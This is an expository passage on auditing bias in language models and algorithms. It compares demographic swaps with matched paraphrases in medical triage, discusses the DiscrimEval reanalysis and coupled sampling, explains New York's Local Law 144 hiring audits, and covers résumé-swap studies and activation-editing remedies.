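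For example, suppose a model approves everyone with a certain feature, and half of each group has it, so approval rates are equal. If group membership doesn't affect the feature, the model is counterfactually fair. But the data would look the same if everyone with the feature would have lacked it in the other group, and everyone without it would have had it. In that case, changing any person's group would change the model's decision about them.

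Conversely, Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity under certain conditions, one of which is that the background factors it uses can be calculated exactly from the person's group and features. Lee's *u* meets that condition because it can be calculated from group and years in the job, but the *u* in the postcode example does not, because a southern address leaves a wide range of values possible. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of university admissions in which nothing influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables.

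So Rosenblatt and Witter have a practical point, even though the definitions differ. Under the simple assumptions that many causal analyses make, a counterfactually fair model must have equal approval rates across groups, and an outcome audit can check this without a causal model. The only further requirements of counterfactual fairness are claims about individuals, which the data cannot confirm.

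The Berkeley case also shows why equal rates may be the wrong requirement. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within departments, the gap largely disappeared. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population vanishes or reverses within its parts. The overall gap violates demographic parity, and it also violates counterfactual fairness if sex influences the choice of department. It would not count as unfair under a test that changes only an applicant's sex and holds the department fixed. The choice between these tests depends on whether the university should be held responsible for which departments women applied to, just as the choice in the bank's case depends on whether the bank should be held responsible for where its applicants live.

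## Medical triage models: gender swaps compared with paraphrases

Changing a patient's gender in a written case history also changes the wording, unlike in a table, where a tester can change that entry alone. Language models often respond differently to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured both effects on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions with four possible answers each. They left out questions in which gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% for paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender.

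The flip rates for the gender swap and the paraphrase differ by about seven questions out of 919, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but an auditor who ran only the swap would probably report gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers about half as often, though in its case the swap did have a larger effect, changing 7.4% of answers compared with 6.0% for the paraphrase (p = 0.04). Yang and colleagues conclude that a bias test on a language model needs to be paired with a stability test, and they reran several published audits with one added.

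### What a swap changes besides gender

To measure the effect of gender on a model's answer, a tester has to indicate the patient's gender in words. A case history might open with "a 45-year-old woman", use "she" ten times, or include the label "gender: female". Each version gives the model different tokens, which could change the answer for reasons that have little to do with gender.

"Treatment variation irrelevance" is the assumption in causal inference that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Yang and colleagues argue that edits to a prompt violate this assumption, so a swap always measures the effects of the attribute and its wording together. A tester could limit the conclusion to one exact wording, or try many wordings and check that the effect persists. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much change rewording alone would produce, and count only the change beyond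 that amount.

For a fair comparison, the paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the gender swap does. As GPT-5.2 reworded 100 patient descriptions more heavily, from 5% of the tokens to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers more often. The rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could stay at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. If the swap and the paraphrase differ in size, the comparison can therefore understate or overstate the effect of changing the patient's gender.

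They therefore measured the share of tokens that each gender swap changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. One patient, a 28-year-old woman, wrote about a "somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. Changing her gender altered one of the 58 tokens, and the paraphrase also altered one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

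This matches the number of tokens but not their importance. In a medical text, "somewhat" describes how bad a symptom is, so replacing it might justify a change in the model's output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a case history is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. They also acknowledge that paraphrases that change the meaning make their test too strict, because it then detects bias only if the model reacts more strongly to gender than to a real clinical difference. Clinicians could check whether the paraphrases preserve meaning, much as Fryer and colleagues had people rate rewritten comments.

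### Measuring the change

To catch changes that a flip rate misses, Yang and colleagues use the model's output probabilities. If *P* is the distribution over answers for the original text, *Q* the distribution for the edited text and *M* the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

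The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is 0.021 and the answer is still "yes". If it lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, the JSD is 0.007, but the answer changes to "no".

Each case has one divergence for the gender swap and one for the paraphrase, and a paired t-test checks whether the mean difference is above zero. Suppose four patients have divergences of 0.021, 0.007, 0.015 and 0.009 under the swap, and 0.012, 0.010, 0.004 and 0.006 under the paraphrase. The means are 0.013 and 0.008, so the swap changed the model's output more on average. The four differences are 0.009, −0.003, 0.011 and 0.003, with a mean of 0.005 and a standard error of about 0.003. The p-value is about 0.11, which is too high to attribute the excess to gender.

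Neither measure records direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

$$\Delta_i=\beta\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here Δ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and *d* is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse. If making a man's biography female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.6, and making a woman's biography male raises them by 0.4, the average change is only −0.1 because the two changes partly cancel. The regression reverses the sign of the second change and gives β = −0.5, meaning that describing the person as a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on average.

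### MedPerturb with and without a baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human readers on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. The tests of gender and style used 50 GPT-4-written descriptions of cancer patients and 50 health questions from Reddit. Llama 3 8B produced four edited versions of each, with the gender swapped, the gender removed, hedges such as "maybe" added, or exclamations and words such as "really" added. Four models and a panel of 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come to a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as a lab test.

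Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited text well. Mutual information was higher for the students than for the models on nearly every comparison, and the researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians.

Mutual information is a poor measure for that comparison because its maximum depends on how much the answers vary. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to the resources question in 99 of 100 original cases. A model like that can score at most about 0.08 bits, even if no edit changes an answer, while a reader who says "yes" half the time can score up to 1 bit. The students recommended staying at home much more often than the models did, so their maximum score was probably higher. Their lower agreement with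 one another also counts against the idea that they were more consistent judges than the models.

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on two Llama 3.1 models, this time comparing the edits with paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all 5 involved the exclamation edit on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

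Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with sampling noise. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. They drew ten answers to every version and checked whether the edited text gave a different mix of answers from the original. The table shows how many of the three questions each edit significantly affected. An effect counts as larger than a paraphrase's if any of the five measures detected it.

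| Edit | More than sampling noise, 8B | More than sampling noise, 70B | More than a paraphrase, 8B | More than a paraphrase, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges added | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclamations added | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 14 effects above sampling noise, only 2 remained when gender swaps were compared with paraphrases. Differences between the tests may explain some of that drop. The noise test used sampled answers and checked only whether two sets differed, while the paraphrase test used other measures and required the gender swap to have a larger average effect than the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of comparing with paraphrases.

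The style results also depend strongly on the baseline. Many effects of hedges and exclamations became significant when Yang and colleagues used a fixed sentence about a family member coming to the appointment as the baseline instead of a paraphrase. Both edits change far more text than one added sentence does, with a median of more than half the original's tokens. Among the edits that changed more than a fifth of the text, even the paraphrases usually changed too little, and only 43 of 196 came within half a point of the target. This shortfall makes the null results for style more convincing and the two positive ones less so. For the gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases hit the target, and gender had no significant effect against either baseline.

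But a less stable model can pass this kind of test more easily. When the two models were asked whether patients could manage at home, the gender swap shifted their sampled answers by almost the same amount, with divergences of 0.020 and 0.019. The result was significant only for the 70B model, because its repeated answers varied less than half as much as the other model's. On MedQA too, the swap had a larger effect than the paraphrase only in the steadier model. A developer could therefore turn a failed bias test into a pass by making the model more erratic. Auditors should report the paraphrase flip rate as a fault in its own right, because a model that changes one diagnosis in seven after a harmless rewording puts patients of any gender at risk.

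### Can the method find a real effect?

Yang and colleagues checked the method with questions whose answers they knew. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the 8B model changed its answer 87% of the time and the 70B model 96%. These rates were 84 and 96 points higher than the rates for paraphrases. When they instead made the patient a year older and asked the same question, the effect on the 8B model was not significant on four of the five measures and barely significant on the fifth (p = 0.046).

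A method that detects an 84-point difference could still miss a 5-point bias. With 100 cases and a paraphrase flip rate of 6%, a gender swap would have to flip about 18% of decisions to reach the corrected threshold, assuming the swap and the paraphrase flip cases independently. Measures based on probabilities can detect smaller effects. In simulations where the effect size was known, the JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate and mutual information nearly always missed. However, the simulated edits pushed each case up or down at random, whereas discrimination usually pushes one group's cases in the same direction.

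Yang and colleagues ran a test of that second kind on occupations, using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, from the Bias in Bios dataset. They asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. Compared with paraphrasing a biography, making it female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either result.

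In the larger model, the flip rate under the swap was only 0.7 percentage points above the rate under the paraphrase, or about 31 biographies. A log-odds shift of 0.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, but few biographies were near 50%. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the models were nearly certain about most people, and the shift didn't change those answers. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flips in the 8B model were no longer significant (p = 0.09), while the regression still detected the shift easily. As with Lee's loan application, the penalty exists even where the decision stays the same, and it would change more decisions in a task with less obvious answers.

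### DiscrimEval and the direction of bias

The direction of a shift matters most in the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a test set from the AI company Anthropic. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 decision scenarios, such as approving a loan, granting parole or ordering a medical test, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person described. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, gave to "yes".

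The discrimination score is the average difference in log-odds compared with a 60-year-old white man. It was positive for women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and negative for people over 60. The scores for race and for non-binary people were smaller when names, rather than explicit labels, signalled race and gender.

Yang and colleagues ran 14 of these comparisons on the two Llama models. The raw shifts resembled those in Claude 2.0, especially in the larger model:

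| Compared with a 60-year-old white man | Shift in log-odds of "yes", 8B | Shift in log-odds of "yes", 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| Black | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Asian | +0.15 | +0.69 |
| Hispanic | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| Native American | +0.19 | +0.89 |
| Aged 20 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Aged 80 | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Aged 100 | −0.16 | −0.72 |

A shift of +1.00 would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons showed a significantly larger shift than a matched paraphrase in either model. Yang and colleagues describe the demographic signal as statistically indistinguishable from the models' response to rewording, but add that the results on Llama do not contradict the original results on Claude.

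The tests behind this result measured only the size of each change. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because each comparison is with a single reference person, so the swaps do not run in both directions as they do for biographies. A tester could still subtract the paraphrase's shift from the demographic shift in each scenario and average the signed differences. Suppose rewording moves the log-odds up or down at random with a standard deviation of 2, and describing the person as Black adds a steady +1 to random movement of the same kind. Over 70 scenarios, the signed average would be about 3 standard errors above zero, enough to pass even the corrected threshold. For small changes, the JSD grows roughly with the square of the shift. The average squared shift would be 5 for the demographic edit and 4 for the paraphrase, a difference of only about 0.9 standard errors, so a test based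 on the JSD would miss the bias that the signed average detects.

Tamkin and colleagues had also tried the other remedy for the wording problem, which is to vary the wording. They rewrote the scenarios in six styles, including a bulleted list, an emotional plea and a message full of typing errors. The size of the effects changed but the direction generally held. (Reworded templates did reverse some conclusions about sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so this was not a foregone result.)

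The attempts to reduce the effect also suggest that Claude 2.0 was reacting to more than unfamiliar wording. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or that the model should ignore the demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions kept a correlation of about 92% with the original ones. If unfamiliar wording were the only cause, an instruction about discrimination probably wouldn't have removed most of the effect while leaving the decisions otherwise much the same.

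### Why a flip rate can hide unequal treatment

Random changes of answer can also hide a small bias. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often clinical agents, which order tests and choose treatments in several steps, change an action when run again on an unchanged case. Their main model did so in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate varied by action, from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

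For a yes-or-no action, they derive exactly how this instability combines with bias. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" for the original patient and *p′* the probability after the swap. With one answer to each version,

$$P(\text{flip})=\tfrac12\bigl[2p(1-p)+2p'(1-p')\bigr]+(p'-p)^2$$

The first part of the flip rate is how often repeated answers to the same version differ, averaged over the two versions. The second part is the square of the swap's effect, so a difference of 10 percentage points in treatment adds just 1 percentage point to the flip rate.

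Suppose a model recommends an opioid to a man with a probability of 0.5 and to an otherwise identical woman with a probability of 0.4. If the model were run twice on 1,000 such men, about 500 recommendations would change, with 250 men gaining the drug and 250 losing it. Changing each patient's gender to female would also change about 500 recommendations, but 300 patients would lose the drug and 200 would gain it. The flip rate would be 50% in both tests, even though the model would recommend the drug to about 100 fewer women than men. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of flips in each direction, and a split of 300 to 200 is far outside what chance would produce. This comparison can still miss biases that run in opposite directions in different cases, because they can cancel out.

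The effects of paraphrasing do not always cancel out when averaged. In one test by Yang and colleagues, rewording pain cases changed the average probability that GPT-2 would deny treatment in all 28 comparisons, though only 18 remained significant after correction. A paraphrasing model may change texts in a consistent way, such as making each one slightly more formal, so it is worth checking the direction of the paraphrases' effect as well as that of the gender swap.

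### Coupled sampling

A tester who controls how the model picks its tokens can remove much of the random disagreement. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this by recording the random numbers behind one answer and reusing them for the edited version. At each step, the model gives every possible token *t* a probability *D*ₜ. The sampler adds a random number *U*ₜ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

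$$\arg\max_t\ \bigl(\log D_t+U_t\bigr)$$

This method produces each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. But if an edit leaves the probabilities unchanged, reusing the same random numbers gives the same token.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used coupled sampling to compare different models on the same prompt. They prove that when there are only two possible answers, coupled answers disagree with probability |*p′* − *p*|, and always in the same direction. The same calculation holds for one model and two versions of a case. In the opioid example, coupled sampling would change about 100 recommendations instead of 500, and in every one a woman would lose the drug. In the paper's experiments, coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples for the same accuracy and helped most when the two models were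 similar.

For a one-word answer, a tester with the probabilities could subtract one from the other, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note. Coupling is more useful for longer outputs. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random numbers. After the change, most of the original men's incomes fell or stayed the same, and most of the original women's rose or stayed the same. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so an outcome audit comparing medians would have found no gap.

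Even with coupling, a small change in wording can alter a model's output. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the captain in a generated story from Lyra to Maeve, the plot changed partway through, and removing the word "trusty" from the description of the ship also changed the text. Yang and colleagues regard coupling and paraphrases as complementary, since the first controls for random sampling and the second for the effect of rewording.

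### How much bias a null result leaves open

When a swap has no more effect than a paraphrase, the tester has failed to separate the effect of the attribute from that of the wording. This does not show that the model is unbiased, though a list of non-significant results can easily be read that way. Yang and colleagues replicated Q-Pain, an older study of pain treatment, using the same model, GPT-2 Large. Treatment differed significantly between 5 of 28 pairs of demographic groups, and for 4 of those 5 pairs a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. They argue that this casts doubt on race as the cause, but the swap and the paraphrase can both have real effects. Three of the five differences put Asian men at a disadvantage, as in the original study, and a general sensitivity to wording does not explain why the same group would be at a disadvantage each time.

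A control that closely resembles the demographic swap can be more informative than a paraphrase. One test in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaces a name with another associated with the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", to measure the effect of changing the name without changing the group. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserts "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same point in a sentence. Across five models, the average score on a selection task rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". The demographic words clearly had a larger effect than the control, but the test used only one neutral word, and others might have moved the score more.

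The tester can also state how large a bias the data rule out. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models the 50 Q-Pain cases and six cases of their own, varying the patient across four races and two sexes. They compared the results for each patient with those for a white man in the same case, using the same random seed, which is a simple form of coupling. Their larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of its 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction.

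For pain ratings, they could go further and show that every difference was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were smaller than a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was much weaker. In the smaller study, of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points and describe the result as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

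The choice of model affected the responses far more than the patient's identity did. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration, although some of that range may come from differences in prompt format and serving software. A swap test on a single configuration would miss this variation because it compares patients only within the same model.

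## Hiring tools: résumé swaps and New York's required bias audits

Researchers usually test hiring tools with an attribute swap, changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the tool still recommends an interview. New York City instead requires employers to commission an outcome audit. A tool can pass either test and fail the other. With language models, the result of a swap can also depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the candidate.

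### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets employers and employment agencies use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, use or distribute the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

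The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set the details in a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. So an employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight doesn't need an audit.

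For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward, then compares it with the share for the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rule includes an invented example with these groups, among others:

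| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. The usual benchmark is a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the full example, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below 0.8, and selecting one more of these 17 women would raise their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could leave their ratio out, because New York's rule allows this for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The summary must then justify the exclusion and still give the category's size and selection rate.

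Analyzing sex and race together can reveal gaps that neither shows alone. In the rule's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and women have an impact ratio of 0.82. But Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because only 3 of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men.

That example uses the "scoring rate", which replaces the selection rate when a tool gives scores. It is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, so it doesn't depend on the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

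The auditor must use records of the tool's real use, unless there are too few for a statistically significant result. Several employers can pool their records. Before using the tool, an employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each category's size, rate and impact ratio. It must also publish the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The rule's first example has 250 such people, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The employer does not have to publish anything about the applicants' qualifications.

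### How many employers publish an audit

Few employers have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an early study in which students visited the websites of 391 employers. Of the 267 that had open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice telling candidates about a tool. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

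An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or gives the tool too little weight for the rule to apply. The published ratios are also hard to interpret. Most of the audits in the early study met the federal rule of thumb, but employers with poor ratios had a reason not to publish, or to change how they used the tool so that they no longer needed an audit.

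Enforcement has done little to resolve this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how DCWP handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while DCWP had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

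A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, with every day of unlawful use counted separately. A year of daily use without an audit could cost up to $546,500 if DCWP imposed the maximum penalties. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

### Two tools and the same 200 applicants

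Even a fully enforced audit would measure only one kind of bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, with the following experience:

| Experience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or more | 50 | 30 |
| 3 years to just under 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Under 3 years | 30 | 50 |

One tool recommends an interview for anyone with at least 5 years of experience. Another requires 5 years from men but only 3 from women, and it infers each applicant's sex from their name.

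| | Same threshold for everyone | Lower threshold for women |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50% | 50% |
| Women selected | 30% | 50% |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Decisions that change when the name is swapped | 0 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

The tool with a single threshold has an impact ratio far below 0.8, yet no name swap changes its decisions. The gap comes entirely from experience, which acts as a proxy for sex, as postcode did for group in the bank example. The tool's fairness depends on whether the job really requires 5 years of experience. Neither test measures that, but the low impact ratio at least gives the employer a reason to check.

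The tool with two thresholds has a perfect impact ratio because its preference for women exactly offsets their shorter experience. The swap test exposes this preference, since changing the gender of the name reverses the decision for all 40 applicants with between 3 and 5 years of experience. The 20 women would lose their interviews, and the 20 men would gain them. An employer worried about the published ratio could switch from the first tool to this one and appear to have solved the problem.

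An auditor could also detect the second tool's preference without altering any résumés, by comparing men and women with similar experience. Among those with 3 to 5 years, the tool selects every woman and no men. But Local Law 144 doesn't require this comparison, and the comparison is harder to make for real jobs, where candidates differ in many ways and few are close matches.

### How company details change the result of a swap

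The preference in this example is fixed, so a swap test would find it whatever other information the employer gave the tool. A language model's bias, however, can depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model could treat candidates almost equally in a simple test but unequally once the prompt described a real company.

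Researchers took 120 real résumés from information technology workers, left out 9 very long ones, and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. They then asked models whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open-weight models. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the main results average over all four.

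In the simple version of the test, these instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for every open model. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The three commercial models also changed, but the effect depended on what else was in the prompt:

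| Prompt for the commercial models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| Meta's details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | No measurable gap |
| Meta's details, reasoning, and "only accept candidates in the top 10%" | The gap returned |

(The last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to be that selective.)

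Every gap that realistic context produced favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were smaller. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, and 15 for one combination of model, context and instruction. Tamkin and colleagues had found shifts in the same direction in Claude 2.0. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it. They also found gaps when they used details from General Motors and Palantir.

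Karvonen and Marks did not compare the name swaps with paraphrases, but the effect ran in the same direction across models, so arbitrary reactions to wording are unlikely to explain it.

An 11-point gap in interview rates produces a lower impact ratio when the employer is more selective. If a model recommends interviews for 61% of Black candidates and 50% of white candidates, the ratio for white candidates is 0.82, just above the usual benchmark of 0.8. If the rates are 21% and 10%, the ratio is 0.48.

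An employer can't rely on a vendor's swap test unless the test used the employer's own prompt. A required bias audit has an advantage because it normally uses decisions the tool made in practice, with whatever company details the prompts contained. But pooling data from several employers can hide a gap that affects only one of them. If ten employers have equal numbers of applicants, and one employer's prompt produces an 11-point gap while the others' produce none, the pooled gap is only about 1 point. An employer might also change its prompt the day after the audit and not need another audit for a year.

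Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave Black and female candidates interview rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher, and its decision on 63 résumés changed when the name did. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning about any of those résumés.

Removing names may not help either. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white and in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college signals prestige and other things besides race, so this result alone does not show that race was the cause.

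### Editing the model's internal activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender from inside the open models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks used Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios to average a model's activations for each group, then subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the difference to get a direction *u* in which the activations tend to differ between, for example, Black and white candidates.

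They then took the midpoint *b* between the two groups' averages along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the method moves every activation *v* to the midpoint, for race and gender at once:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

Here *d* is race or gender, and ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction *u*. If one group averages 2 along the race direction and the other averages 6, the midpoint is 4. Activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4, and their components at right angles to the race direction stay the same. Steering, which Anderson and colleagues tried on tables, would leave the two activations 3 apart.

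The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the college résumés, although Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from other text. That is their best evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race rather than to the colleges' prestige.

The edit somewhat reduced the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. An employer using a commercial model can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's activations.

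The edit also wouldn't close a gap caused by differences in experience, like the one in the single-threshold example. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. Since adding context changed the results so much, adding a job description might change them again.

### Scoring contact-centre staff

Employers also use language models to assess people after hiring them. In contact centres, a model may read the transcript of a call, answer questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" and write coaching notes. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed the agent's identity or manner of speaking, or added background information. They used Claude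 4 Sonnet to check that edits to the transcript preserved its meaning.

On average, these edits changed between 5.4% and 13.0% of a model's yes-or-no answers. The table shows some of the flip rates, averaged across the models:

| What changed in the transcript | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Agent's ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Agent's gender | 6.8% |
| Formality of the agent's language | 7.1% |
| Strength of the agent's expressions of empathy | 7.9% |
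| Agent's ethnicity, by name and language | 9.7% |

Changing the agent's gender altered about as many answers as replacing "I apologize for the inconvenience" with "Sorry about that" might. As in the medical tests, the 6.8% may mostly reflect instability. The higher rate for ethnicity with language cues may too, because adding a few words of Spanish changes more of the text than replacing a name does.

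A swap can also leave unclear which group is being tested. One of the paper's examples of a gender swap changes "Michael" to "Priya", which also changes the agent's apparent ethnicity.

Information about an agent's history had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. An earlier note that an agent "needs more empathy" shouldn't affect a model's judgment of whether the agent greeted today's customer. If it does, one poor review can make the next more likely, and an agent who received an unfair score because of their gender or ethnicity would continue to be harmed by it in later reviews. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly, which fits what Karvonen and Marks found about instructions.

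### Advice and other open-ended answers

Career advice, like coaching notes, has no yes-or-no decision to flip, so *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) compared its tone. The researchers wrote 30 requests and sent each one to two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, in the name of each of eight people who differed in age, gender and whether they were born in the US. The models answered every request, so a test that counted only refusals would have found no difference.

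The researchers then counted hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" and scored how positive each answer sounded. GPT-4 hedged more with young US-born men than with older US-born women (0.73 versus 0.40, p = 0.012). Llama's answers sounded less positive to older immigrant women than to young immigrant men (0.55 versus 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.047).

These differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers made 224 comparisons, covering 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of two models. About 11 of those would reach p < 0.05 even if identity had no effect. The researchers did not correct for this, and they call the results exploratory.

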